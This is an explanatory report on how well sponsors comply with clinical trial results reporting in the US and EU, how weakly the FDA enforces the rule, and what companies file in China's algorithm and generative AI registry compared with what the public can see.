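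Companies reported 50% of their trials on time, universities 34% and the government 31%, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *Less than half of US clinical trials comply with reporting regulations*. Experience made a larger difference, with sponsors that ran large numbers of trials reporting 66% on time and the least experienced reporting 21%. The most likely explanation is that a large company has staff whose job is to meet the deadline, while a professor running a single trial may never have heard of it. Once a trial was overdue, however, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported.

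DeVito and colleagues also put their method online as the FDAAA TrialsTracker, which names every overdue trial and ranks every sponsor. *The TrialsTracker* describes an earlier version that monitored major companies and research institutions without applying the legal test. Unlike a published study, which is out of date by the time a sponsor reads it, the tracker is updated, so a hospital can look itself up, post its missing results and see its score rise.

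### The European register: companies against universities

The European Union had a simpler rule, which in principle allowed a better measurement. Sponsors had to post results for every drug trial on the EU Clinical Trials Register within 12 months of its end, except for most of the earliest-phase trials. Researchers didn't need to guess who made the drug or where the hospitals were to decide whether the rule covered a trial.

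For *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (2018), Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues downloaded the register in January 2018 and found 7,274 trials with results due. Sponsors had posted results for 3,601 of them (49.5%). This figure includes late results, so the comparable American figure is 63.8%, not 40.9%.

Companies had posted results for 68.1% of their trials, and universities and other non-commercial sponsors for 11.0%. Sponsors with the most trials reached 77.9%, so high reporting rates were achievable for organisations that made the effort. Goldacre and colleagues suggest that many universities did not know about the duty to post results or had not decided whose job it was. Some of the trials had ended as long ago as 2005, and the people who ran them may have moved on or retired.

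The register's data were incomplete and inconsistent. It holds a separate entry for each country in which a trial takes place, and entries for the same trial often conflicted. Of the 11,531 trials marked as finished everywhere, 3,392 (29.4%) had no completion date, so nobody could tell when their results were due. Another 5,754 were marked as finished in some countries but not others, yet 84.2% of these had an end date for the whole trial, which should appear only once every country has finished. Goldacre and colleagues also had to merge sponsors' names by hand, because the same company might appear as both GSK Ltd and GlaxoSmithKline Limited.

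These gaps probably hid some of the least compliant sponsors. Among otherwise eligible trials with no completion date, only 722 of 3,270 (22.1%) had posted results. If all of them were due, including them would lower the overall rate from 49.5% to 41%. About a tenth were probably too recent to be due, so the combined rate would be slightly higher. A sponsor that left a trial's completion date blank was in effect excused from measurement on that trial. Goldacre and colleagues point out that regulators could not have worked out who was complying either if they had no other source of data.

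At the request of the journal's reviewers, the team also searched elsewhere for results from 100 of the unreported trials. They found results for 46 in journals and five in less formal publications, but none for the other 49.

### The newest figures

The TrialsTracker counted 20,855 trials with results due, five times as many as in the 2020 study. Sponsors had reported results for 16,135 of these (77.4%) at some point, according to the Bennett Institute's *All individual Trials*. The figures appear to date from about early 2024, judging by the number of days the tracker listed trials as overdue.

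In April 2026, the FDA reported in *FDA Reminds More Than 2,200 Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Trial Results* that 29.6% of the studies "highly likely" to fall under the reporting duty had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. The agency counted only studies past their deadline and used much the same test as above to decide which studies the duty covered.

| Count of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov | Trials due | Reported on time | Reported at all | No results |
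|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, trials that ended 2008–2012 | 13,327 | 13.4% | 38.3% | 61.7% |
| DeVito and colleagues, September 2019 | 4,209 | 40.9% | 63.8% | 36.2% |
| TrialsTracker, about early 2024 | 20,855 | not in the headline count | 77.4% | 22.6% |
| FDA, 2026 | not disclosed | not disclosed | 70.4% | 29.6% |

Each row counts a different set of trials, so the last column is not a reliable guide to whether compliance improved and then worsened. The 2019 figure covers trials whose results had been due for at most 20 months. By early 2024, the oldest results had been due for six years, so sponsors had far longer to catch up. Some of the rise to 77.4% would have happened even if newer trials were reporting no faster.

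The FDA's figure is even harder to interpret. King & Spalding noted that the agency did not disclose the period it had examined or the split between drugs and devices. If the analysis included trials from before the 2017 rule, for example, it could show a higher share of missing results than the tracker does even if no sponsor had become worse at reporting. The agency also did not give the number of trials behind the percentage or explain whether it had used its confidential files to decide which trials were covered.

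According to the release, the FDA sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials. The number of trials analyzed can't be reliably estimated by dividing 3,000 by 29.6%, which gives about 10,000. The 3,000 include trials whose sponsors had submitted results that had not yet passed quality review, while the 29.6% covers only trials with nothing submitted. The 29.6% also leaves out late reporting, so the on-time rate could be anywhere from very low up to 70.4%.

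Still, the FDA has the best information about which trials are covered, and it had good reason not to exaggerate noncompliance, since it is responsible for enforcement. Its figure is good evidence that a substantial minority of covered trials, probably between a fifth and a third, still have no results on the registry.

There is better evidence that reporting has improved since the early years. In *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, describes a 2025 study he co-authored that compared reporting before and after the 2017 rule. Reporting rates rose, particularly for NIH-funded studies, but many trials still did not comply. A second study he cites again found that large companies were ahead of academic medical centres. Reporting is still slow, even for trials of successful drugs. *Changes in evidence used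 for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that the average time to public results exceeded the one-year limit.

Compliance looks much better for studies that the FDA requests when it approves a drug. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Study*, reports that sponsors had completed such studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs and had published the vast majority of the results, in the registry or elsewhere. This test is looser because publication anywhere counts. But the FDA also has a list of these studies from the day it requests them, so a missing one is easy to notice.

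Campaigners have used the tracker's data to try to shame sponsors into reporting. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) describes a student-led campaign aimed at 39 sponsors with poor records. Their compliance rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026, though it fell at some of them. There was no comparison group, and a change that small could easily have happened without the campaign.

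In Europe, the Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS) has replaced the old register for new trials, and the reporting duty is stricter. Sponsors of all but the earliest trials must post a scientific summary and a summary for lay readers. They have 12 months for trials in adults and six for trials in children, according to a letter to regulators from Health Action International (2026) and other health groups. Clinical Leader's *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting Requirements* (2026) reported that the first study of compliance found fewer than half of the trials had fully met the requirements on time. *Key Finding* (Pkhakadze, 2026) puts the figure at 48%.

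That is almost the same as the 49.5% of 2018, but the two numbers measure different things. In 2018 a trial passed if it had posted any results, however late. In 2026 it failed if the lay summary was missing, if the scientific summary gave no data on the primary outcome, or if the sponsor had blacked the data out. The 2026 researchers had to open the documents to check this. An automated check for the presence of a file would have passed some of these trials and produced a higher compliance rate. The European Medicines Agency, which runs the database, has promised to include the number of trials with results in its quarterly reports, according to TranspariMED's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*. Whether that number reflects the contents of the files will matter, because results from thousands more trials will soon be due.

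### Finding the trials that never registered

All of these rates leave out trials that their sponsors never registered. If the tracker had existed in 2003, GSK's unpublished paroxetine studies would have been missing from it, not listed as overdue. Researchers can look for such trials in several outside lists.

Ethics committees keep one such list, because they must approve a trial before it starts. Researchers take a committee's approvals from a given period and search registries and journals for each trial. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2014 review of 39 groups of trials that compared publication rates for trials drawn from different lists. Journals had published 46.2% of the trials approved by ethics committees and 54.2% of those on registries. The gap would make sense if sponsors who register trials are also more likely to publish them, but the margins of error overlap, so it may be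 due to chance. The review also found that the odds of publication were 2.8 times as high for studies with statistically significant results, so the unpublished trials are not a random sample.

Researchers have used drug regulators' files in a similar way. *Publication of clinical trials on medicinal products* started from trials that the authorities had authorised in Hungary. In Germany, a sponsor must enter a drug trial in the European database before applying for approval, so all German drug trials should be there. *Impact of investigator initiated trials and industry sponsored trials on medical practice* checked 149 of them and found 138 (93%), including 88 of 93 commercial trials and 50 of 56 public ones. Coverage is high, presumably because a sponsor cannot get permission to start without registering. The true figure may be even higher, because the researchers relied on European trial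 numbers mentioned in two other registries, and a trial whose entry omitted the number would look unregistered. However, this method cannot find a trial that is in none of the registries.

Published articles are the easiest list of trials to obtain. *Surgical trials and trial registers* took randomised trials from journals that require registration and looked each one up. This method shows whether journals enforce their own rule and whether sponsors post results. Of 59 registered surgical trials that the researchers followed up on ClinicalTrials.gov, only seven (12%) had posted results there. Starting from articles misses the trials that sponsors never published. The finding mentioned earlier, that only four of 559 published trials had never been registered, is therefore reassuring about published trials but is weak evidence about the rest.

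Funders' lists of grants, like the British one described earlier, include publicly funded trials, published or not, but omit trials that companies fund themselves.

All of these methods are slow because someone has to get access to the files and match each trial by hand, often from a title that has since changed. The tracker can recalculate its rates from a fresh download every week or so, but a study of ethics approvals is usually done once, for one country or one group of committees. As a result, there are up-to-date figures on how many registered trials are late with their results, but only scattered and mostly older ones on how many trials are missing from the registries.

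## What happened to trial sponsors that did not report?

In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to fine sponsors up to $10,000 a day for failing to post results. The agency had imposed no fines by July 2026, and until that spring most sponsors with overdue results had probably never heard from it. The threat was also weaker than it appears, because the daily fine does not start when results become overdue.

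### From a reminder to a fine

The FDA normally begins with a preliminary notice of noncompliance, or pre-notice, which tells a sponsor that a trial's results appear to be overdue and asks it to post them or explain why it doesn't have to. In March 2026, for example, the FDA (2026) wrote to Duchesnay, a Canadian company, about a trial of its drug for nausea in pregnant adolescents. Duchesnay had entered results in the registry's submission system by June 2022 but never finished submitting them, so they did not legally count as submitted. The letter asked for a written answer within 30 days and warned of possible fines, an injunction or prosecution.

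If the results are still missing, FDA staff examine the record again. If they determine that the sponsor broke the rules, the law requires the agency to issue a notice of noncompliance, which it publishes. The sponsor then has another 30 days to correct the violation. Under 2020 guidance, the FDA "generally intends to seek" a fine from a sponsor that does nothing in that time, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

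Under the U.S. Code, the FDA can seek a fine of up to $10,000 for all the violations it brings in one proceeding, however many trials they involve. It can add up to $10,000 a day, but only if the sponsor has received a formal notice and left the violation uncorrected for 30 days. Reminders and pre-notices don't start the 30-day period. Inflation adjustments had raised the daily maximum to $15,107 by April 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors Regarding Unpublished Clinical Trial* (2026).

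The results of the asthma trial described earlier appeared 184 days late. If the FDA never sent a notice, the company faces no daily fine and risks at most the single $10,000 fine. If the company had received a notice on 1 April 2025, a month after its deadline, daily fines could have started at the beginning of May and reached about $1.2 million by September, when the results appeared. The penalty depends much more on when the FDA acts than on how late the sponsor is. The Bennett Institute's website has a counter for the fines that the government "could have imposed", but any total that counts daily fines from the due date depends on notices that the FDA never sent.

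Congress set harsher penalties elsewhere in the same 2007 act. A company that breaks the FDA's requirements for post-approval drug safety studies faces fines of up to $250,000 per violation. If the violation continues after a written notice, the fine doubles every 30 days, up to a total of $10 million.

The government can also press sponsors when they want something from it. Companies filing certain marketing applications must certify that they have complied with the registry rules. Knowingly lying on the form is a crime, though Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals heightened enforcement focus on ClinicalTrials.gov compliance* (2026) calls prosecution highly unlikely. The certification requirement may be one reason companies report more of their trials on time than universities, which seldom apply to market a drug. Universities have more to fear from the NIH, which can withhold grants from researchers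 who have not reported earlier trials, according to the student-led campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM).

### The FDA's record

As of 24 April 2026, the FDA had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight notices of noncompliance since 2021, according to *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026). The FDA's *Pre-Notices for Potential Noncompliance* page lists about 150 letters up to March 2024, only 15 of them from before 2020. The FDA sent none between March 2016 and late February 2020, although the first results under the 2017 rule fell due in January 2018. The recipients include Novartis, many small biotech companies and some individual doctors.

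Comparing that list with the notices on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page shows how slowly a case moves. The table leaves out one notice, to an individual doctor, that had no date on the FDA's page.

| Sponsor | Pre-notice | Notice of noncompliance | Months between | Response letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleron Pharma | July 2020 | April 2021 | 9 | December 2021 |
| An individual doctor | July 2020 | August 2021 | 13 | December 2021 |
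| Accuitis | October 2020 | July 2021 | 9 | May 2022 |
| Ocugen | July 2021 | April 2022 | 9 | August 2022 |
| Light Sciences Oncology | February 2022 | July 2023 | 17 | November 2023 |
| FADOI Foundation | September 2023 | December 2024 | 15 | September 2025 |
| Mezzion Pharma | December 2023 | January 2026 | 25 | None listed |

A pre-notice asks for action within 30 days, but the FDA took at least nine months to issue each of these notices, and more than two years in Mezzion's case. Daily fines cannot build up in that time. In a reply to a petition, the FDA (2024) defended the delays, saying that a sponsor working diligently on its results should have time to finish. It also said that all five notices issued by December 2023 had been resolved.

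The enforcement page still listed no fines in July 2026, and none seem to have followed by the end of November. The FDA kept sending letters, however. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reported that Duchesnay and Addex received letters in October. Duchesnay had already received a pre-notice in March, so its October letter was probably a formal notice, which would make this the quickest escalation so far.

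### The messages of March 2026

On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 sponsors about more than 3,000 trials, asking them to post missing results or finish the National Library of Medicine's quality review. The number of sponsors contacted was more than nine times the number of pre-notices the FDA had sent in twelve years. But the messages were a milder, additional step before any pre-notice, so ignoring them did not bring a sponsor closer to a fine.

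Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said in the announcement that companies were "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". Wicks and Clissold, lawyers in the field, think deliberate concealment is less common than missed deadlines, staff turnover, confusion about who is responsible, or a sponsor that no longer exists. Lawyers have an interest in interpreting their clients' failures charitably. Still, the least experienced sponsors have the worst record, which fits the lawyers' explanation better than Makary's. Neither explanation covers every case, since companies are better than other sponsors at meeting deadlines but also more likely to leave an overdue trial unreported.

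It is unclear whether reporting rose after the FDA's messages. The FDA shared no specifics about them (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*), so outsiders cannot easily follow the trials concerned. Sponsors post some overdue results every month without prompting, so a higher total on the tracker since March would be weak evidence that the messages worked. The FDA could have measured the effect cheaply by messaging a random half of the sponsors in March and the rest some months later.

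Makary is no longer commissioner. Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) described him as a former commissioner in June. On 1 December, Gardner (2026) reported in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* that some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term. The October letters suggest that enforcement staff are carrying on, but someone more senior would have to decide to seek the first fine.

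### Why the FDA seldom acted

Before the 2017 rule, the limits of the duty to report were so uncertain that the FDA would have had trouble proving a sponsor had broken it. The FDA did not issue its guidance on fines until August 2020.

In February 2020, a federal court in New York found that the rule had excused too many sponsors. The government had held that if a trial ended before January 2017 and the product was unapproved at the time, the sponsor never had to post results, even if the FDA approved the product later. Charles Seife, a journalism professor, and others had challenged this in *Seife v. HHS*. Certara's *New FDA Guidance on Penalties Relating to ClinicalTrials.gov* points out that some entries that had complied with the rules until then could now count as noncompliant. The ruling expanded the FDA's caseload by up to a decade of older trials, which have the least complete registry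 entries, without providing extra staff to check them.

Staff time limits the FDA's enforcement. The agency says no software can reliably tell which trials the law covers, so employees have to read confidential files before they write to a sponsor. The same budget pays for other work, such as reviewing inspections of the people who run trials. Imposing a fine also takes a lot of work relative to the amount, which starts at $10,000. The agency must gather evidence and witnesses and show that a violation is more likely than not. The sponsor can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, then appeal to a board in the health department and after that to a federal court.

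The FDA has also chosen not to act more often. In February 2023 UAEM petitioned it to send at least 250 pre-notices a year, to publish them, and to fine sponsors that ignore formal notices. A year later the agency agreed only to publish the pre-notices, which it had already begun to do in December 2023. It would not commit to a number of pre-notices, and it rejected the request for fines by citing *Heckler v. Chaney*, a 1985 Supreme Court case under which enforcement decisions are generally left to an agency's "absolute discretion". The FDA also has discretion over formal notices, because it must issue one only after determining that a sponsor has broken the rules, and it decides when to make that determination.

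UAEM also wanted the FDA to concentrate on drugs that patients already take, but the FDA gives priority to unapproved products. This is partly because an approved drug has a label and a published FDA review, both based on fuller data than a registry entry. The paroxetine case weakens this argument, because a label for adults did not make up for the unpublished trials in children. However, the FDA says it also focuses on trials in children and other vulnerable groups, so it might treat a similar case today as urgent.

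### The audit of the NIH

The NIH funds many university trials, so it can apply pressure that the FDA cannot. In August 2022 the health department's inspector general concluded that the NIH had not ensured that all the trials it funded, whether run by its own scientists or by outside researchers, followed the reporting rules. According to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, the NIH has since sent more than 300 letters of potential noncompliance to institutions that hold its grants, which is more than the number of pre-notices the FDA had sent since 2013. These institutions can hire staff to fix the problem for every trial they run. But the number of letters doesn't show how many led institutions to report results, or whether anyone lost money.

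### Pressure from outside the FDA

Several other groups have tried to make sponsors report, with mixed success. The journal editors' 2005 deadline had the largest measured effect, but it applied only to registering a trial and gave nobody a reason to post results on the registry afterwards.

The evidence that public rankings improve reporting is weaker. On-time reporting stayed flat in the early period of the Bennett Institute's tracker, and the small gain after UAEM's student campaign could easily have happened without it. Rankings are useful to a hospital that already wants to improve, because they help it find its unreported trials, but there is little evidence that they get indifferent sponsors to report.

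The evidence for funders' rules is somewhat better. Reporting improved more after 2017 among NIH-funded trials, as one would expect if the NIH's own reporting policy added something to the federal rule. However, the NIH adopted its policy at the same time as the federal rule took effect, so their effects cannot be fully separated.

In Britain, a parliamentary committee pressed universities in 2019 about results missing from the European register, and they later posted many of them. The universities were also under pressure from the European version of the tracker, so the committee may not have been the only cause. The effect did not carry over to the American registry, where the universities had few legal duties. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that, as of October 2020, only 26 of their trials there (1.6%) had been reported in line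 with the World Health Organization's advice. Those that posted results after the 395-day mark took an average of 981 days.

European regulators have done no better than the FDA. Compliance is only about half on both the old EU register and its replacement, so a clear legal duty was evidently not enough. Pressure seems to have worked best when it came from someone who controlled something the sponsor needed, such as publication or a grant, and who checked compliance before providing it.

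### Would fines work better?

The FDA defends voluntary compliance by arguing that its letters work. Califf and colleagues call the agency's step-by-step approach "very effective" for the trials that receive notices. They also worry that too much attention to the FDA distracts universities and companies from publishing the many more trials that the law does not cover. They are right that the FDA could not fine sponsors for failing to report those trials.

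The agency's evidence is weaker than it sounds, though. The FDA reported that more than 430 inspections since 2017 had found few violations, but its own 2026 analysis found no results for 29.6% of the trials that were probably covered, so the sponsors it inspects are evidently not typical. It also closes some cases without results, for instance when the company no longer exists, so not every closed case is a success. Above all, the success of letters among the few sponsors who receive them is not evidence about the rest.

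The campaign group UAEM describes the formal notices as highly successful and concludes that the FDA should send many more and follow them with fines. The FDA's current pace supports the call for more letters. Between March 2024 and April 2026 it sent about 80 pre-notices, or some 40 a year. At that rate, if each letter dealt with one trial, the agency would need about 75 years to get through the 3,000 trials behind its March messages. At UAEM's 250 a year it would still need 12 years, and new trials become overdue all the time.

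The case for fines is harder to judge because nobody has ever paid one. A daily fine could ruin a single doctor but hardly affect a large company. The law partly addresses this by requiring the FDA to consider a violator's ability to pay, history and degree of blame. A more serious problem is that a sponsor can wait for a formal notice, post its results within 30 days and never owe a daily fine. At present that notice usually comes years after the deadline, if at all. Even a sponsor certain that the FDA would eventually fine it would have little financial reason to report on time.

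The fines would therefore deter lateness only if notices went out soon after results fell due. The FDA's main obstacle to sending them sooner is having to check each trial by hand. It could reduce that work by requiring sponsors to declare, when they register, whether the law covers their trial, and by publishing their answers. Until notices are faster, imposing a few fines would probably recover some long-overdue results from stubborn sponsors and alarm others into checking their records, but it would do little about the majority who are simply late.

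## What do companies file in China's algorithm registry, and what does the public see?

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) requires companies to file when they want to launch a product, whereas American clinical trial sponsors must report results after a trial is over, when the FDA often has nothing left to withhold. Companies have to submit lists of training data, risk reports and, for large models, lists of blocked keywords. The CAC publishes a few lines from each filing.

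### Who has to file

The filing duty dates from rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. They cover software that chooses which posts, videos or search results a user sees, and software that assigns work, such as a delivery platform's dispatch system. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, translates the main articles. Article 24 gives providers of services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" ten working days from launch to file. Article 27 requires the same providers to carry out a security assessment.

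The rules define neither phrase, and the CAC interprets them broadly. According to Pi and colleagues, the duty covers chatbots, image generators and models that the public can use through an API (a connection that lets other software call the model), wherever the developer is based. In July 2026 the CAC's Beijing office published an *Announcement on Seven Filed On-Device Generative AI Services for Phones* (2026). The seven include Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on Apple's phones.

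The deep synthesis rules, in force from January 2023, extended the same filing duty to software that generates text, speech, music, images or virtual people. In *A Panoramic Analysis of China's AI Regulations*, Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, think the rules may also cover short-video platforms, AI dubbing and virtual idols. Both the company that offers a service to users and the "technical supporter" that supplies the technology behind it must file. One company can file the same system in both roles, so the registry has more entries than systems. Baidu, for example, has filed its ERNIE model once as the provider of a consumer app and once as the technical supporter of products for business clients.

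Article 17 of the August 2023 generative AI measures repeats the requirement almost word for word. The latest addition, a set of rules on services that imitate human companions, took effect in July 2026, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *AI Monthly* (2026).

### Algorithm filing, model filing and app registration

Between 2022 and 2023, the CAC added a second procedure for generative AI alongside the first, a change that is not apparent from these rules alone. Chinese lawyers call the result a "dual registration system", though the regulator has not used the term.

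Bit Wise interviewed several of these lawyers between April and June 2024. They described algorithm filing, the original procedure, as relatively easy and largely a formality. A company completes it online, and for many products that is the only step. If a generative AI product is open to the public, the authorities then ask for a model filing, in which officials test the product, sometimes over several rounds. The lawyers disagreed about details, such as whether the company or the CAC starts the process, and some thought model filing also applied to products meant only for business customers. Pi and colleagues, writing about eighteen months later, also describe algorithm filing as a procedural check and model filing as a substantive review. They add that the face-to-face part of model filing has no explicit basis in law, although a 2025 national safety standard now serves as its benchmark.

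This helps to explain why two scholars reached opposite conclusions about the system. Angela Huyue Zhang reported lawyers' observations that many AI firms only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote that officials treated registration more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan on public chatbots. The model filing is in effect a licence, while the algorithm filing is much closer to what Friedman meant by registration. The ten-day period in Article 24 also makes sense only for a list that a company joins after launch.

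A third, lighter procedure is for the many companies whose apps send users' questions to someone else's model. If that model has already completed its filing, the app needs only to register (*dengji*) with the local CAC office, which then allows it to go online, according to the Beijing office's *Announcement on Registered Generative AI Services* (2026). *Has Your Company Filed Its AI?*, by the Chinese lawyers Zhu and Lü (2026), says that businesses often give too little thought to whether they can launch as soon as they have connected to a large model. If the service is open to the public, they generally cannot.

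### One filing from start to finish

Suppose a company in Chengdu has trained its own model and wants to launch a homework chatbot for children. It first submits an algorithm filing on the CAC's website.

The first part of the form covers the company and gives the CAC a named person to contact if something goes wrong. The company uploads its business licence, identity documents for its legal representative and for the employee responsible for the algorithm, proof that this employee works there, a signed letter of commitment, and the record or licence that any website or app needs to operate in mainland China.

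The second part concerns the algorithm. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022), which examines the screenshots in the registry's user manual. The company must name every open-source and self-built dataset it used to train the model and give the source of each. It must also state whether the model takes in biometric or other personal information. Other fields cover the model's architecture, the algorithm's logic and the measures against risk.

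The company also uploads a self-assessment of its system's security risks. The CAC has seven templates for these reports, one for each type of algorithm. A chatbot provider has to cover model security, data security and how it controls harmful content. A delivery platform has to explain how it evaluates its dispatch system's decisions, and a video app has to explain how it keeps its recommendations diverse. Sheehan and Du could not tell from the manual whether the reports were thorough or cursory, and the completed reports are not public.

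In the third part, which covers the product, the company describes where in the app users reach the algorithm, what it does there, how many people use it each month, whether users can switch off personalisation, and how the app protects minors.

A recommendation algorithm's filing would normally end here. Since the homework chatbot uses a large model and is open to the public, the company also has to deal with the provincial CAC office. Bit Wise lists five documents that it must supply:

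- a security self-assessment, which for a large model also covers training data in more depth;
- the service agreement that users accept;
- the annotation rules, which are the instructions given to the people who label or grade the training data;
- a list of keywords that the service will block;
- a set of test questions for evaluating the model's answers.

The company then creates test accounts so that officials can use the chatbot before launch. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced this testing to other agencies, which they did not name. The CAC has not announced what the testers look for. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected them to focus on content, which is plausible because the 2023 measures require a chatbot's output to reflect "core socialist values". If the testers dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again. One lawyer said that a company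 cannot really fail, but it can repeat this process for a long time. The delay may lead some companies to seek business customers or foreign markets in the meantime.

It is unclear how provincial and national offices divide the work. Some of Bit Wise's sources thought that provincial offices ran their own tests, while others thought that they only passed documents to Beijing, and practice may differ by province. The filing is complete only when the national CAC accepts it, after which the company receives a filing number. The CAC's *Announcement on Generative AI Services That Have Completed Filing* (2026) requires any generative AI app already online to display the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number, either prominently or on its product page.

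After launch, a company must report changes to its filed information within ten working days. If it closes a recommendation service, it must cancel the filing within twenty working days. Bit Wise also heard that officials were in regular contact with companies whose models were already online. Yet the CAC's announcement recorded a change to only one of the more than 1,100 filed services in September and October 2026. Developers revise their models frequently, so either most revisions do not count as changes to the filing or companies are not reporting them. In both cases, the filing for a model that has been online for a year may not accurately describe the model people now use.

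### What the public gets to read

Pi and colleagues found that the public lists gave six facts about each algorithm: its name, its category, the company, the app, its main purpose and the filing number.

| What the company gives the CAC | What the public list shows |
|---|---|
| Business licence, responsible employee, signed commitment | Company name |
| Names and sources of training datasets, use of personal information | Nothing |
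| Architecture, logic and risk controls | Algorithm name and category |
| Security self-assessment | Nothing |
| Ways into the product, monthly users, protection of minors | App name and main purpose |
| For large models, blocked keywords, annotation rules and test questions | Nothing |

The first thirty entries, which the CAC published in August 2022, had a little more. They included a short account of how each algorithm worked, in words that the company had written for the public. The entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media platform similar to X, amounted to a formula:

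score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

Sheehan and Du remark that someone who knew nothing about Weibo could have guessed its formula, which multiplies a topic's combined popularity by a coefficient. The formula may be accurate, but readers can't calculate anything with it because it doesn't show how Weibo sets the coefficient or measures each kind of popularity. Suppose one topic has a combined popularity of 100 and another has 80. If their coefficients are 0.5 and 0.7, they score 50 and 56, and the less popular topic ranks higher. If both coefficients are 0.6, the order reverses. Without knowing how Weibo sets these values, a reader can't tell why a topic reached the top of the list or vanished from it.

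The public lists were also awkward to use. The CAC released algorithm filings in batches, as Word files that readers had to download and combine by hand. Filed large models were listed separately. Provincial offices announced them on WeChat, a messaging app, and the national CAC compiled the announcements into a list that it updated only twice between its launch and August 2024. The government publishes only successful filings, so the lists don't show how many models are still waiting or how many companies gave up.

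Searching has since become easier. On 9 November 2026 the CAC opened a single website for filings of algorithms, deep synthesis, generative AI and blockchain services, and closed the old algorithm system, according to its *Notice on the Launch of the Filing System for New Internet Technologies and Applications* (2026). IT Home's *Filing System for New Internet Technologies Goes Online* (2026) reports that the public can search the site by company, filing name or filing number. This helps a parent check whether a homework chatbot's filing number is real, but it does not help anyone judge whether the chatbot is safe, because easier searching adds no information to the entries.

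### What outsiders learned from the lists anyway

Pi and colleagues combined the published files and found 5,822 entries from 3,787 companies and other organisations by November 2025. Registrations were few in 2022 and rose sharply from the middle of 2023, almost entirely because of generative AI. Services that offer generative AI directly to users made up 67.3% of all entries, and technical support for such services another 20%. The registry was designed for news feeds and search rankings, but within about three years it had become mainly a list of generative AI products.

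Most of the organisations, 76%, had only one entry. Tencent had the most, with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23, Baidu with 19, SenseTime with 16 and Xiaobing, a former Microsoft research project, with 14. Pi and colleagues read this as a few established firms leading many small ones. That is very likely true of the industry, but the entries are weak evidence for it, because the top five companies hold only 105 of them, under 2% of the total, while organisations with a single entry hold about half. Tencent is dominant because so many people use its products, and companies report their monthly users only to the CAC. The number of entries also depends on how a company divides up its products and on local subsidies for filing, so it is better for tracking industry-wide trends than for ranking companies.

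The Chinese company DeepSeek's first entry in the registry appeared in the batch published in June 2024, seven months before the company launched a large language model that attracted wide attention in January 2025. This timing does not by itself show that the registry gave observers early warning.

The June 2024 entry showed that DeepSeek was active and had filed an algorithm, which is of some use to an analyst already following the company. But the six published facts do not include the computing power used in training, the cost or any test result, so nothing in the entry could have suggested that DeepSeek would matter more than the other companies on the list. People noticed the entry because they already knew what had happened in January 2025. Even by November 2025 DeepSeek had just two entries, so ranking companies by number of filings would have put Xiaobing far above it. Treating each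 newcomer as a possible DeepSeek would have raised thousands of false alarms.

Officials may have been better placed, because they could read the datasets and architecture in DeepSeek's file. It is unknown whether anyone at the CAC drew the right conclusion from them.

The table shows another change, using the CAC's 2026 counts of model filings and app registrations. It combines the November announcement with two earlier ones, reported in TMTPost's *988 Generative AI Services Had Completed Filing by 30 June* (2026) and Yicai's *124 More Generative AI Services Complete Filing in July and August* (2026). These counts should not be added to the 5,822 algorithm filings, because one chatbot can appear on both lists.

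| Period in 2026 | New model filings | New app registrations | Model filings in total | App registrations in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June | 120 | 68 | 988 | 598 |
| July–August | 124 | 133 | 1,112 | 731 |
| September–October | 133 | 224 | 1,245 | 955 |

New model filings barely rose, while new app registrations more than tripled. On 19 November Beijing alone announced another 106 registered apps. If this trend continues, app registrations will soon outnumber model filings, and most generative AI services on the CAC's lists will have gone through the lightest procedure. The figures don't show whether companies were launching more apps or registering existing ones late.

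### Can officials understand and check what they receive?

Companies do not hand over their source code when they file, though the Chinese state may be able to demand it by other means. When the registry began, some observers believed that filings included companies' algorithms or the code behind them, but Sheehan and Du found no sign of this. The manual asks for names, descriptions and uploaded reports. Neither the five documents that Bit Wise lists for large models nor the more recent inventory by Pi and colleagues includes source code or model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A test account lets officials question a chatbot as a customer would, without giving them a copy of it.

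It is less clear how well the CAC understands the filings it receives. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance's staff had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials. That meeting took place in 2022 or earlier, and the regulator has presumably learned a good deal from four years of reading filings. Sheehan and Du expected this. They argue that officials "didn't know what they didn't know" before the registry, and that even a crude first form would help them decide what to ask for next. The later requirements for large models suggest that Sheehan and Du were right. Still, Pi and colleagues, who had three more years of documents to study, call the authorities' ability to verify the detailed submissions uncertain and note that outsiders cannot see what checks take place.

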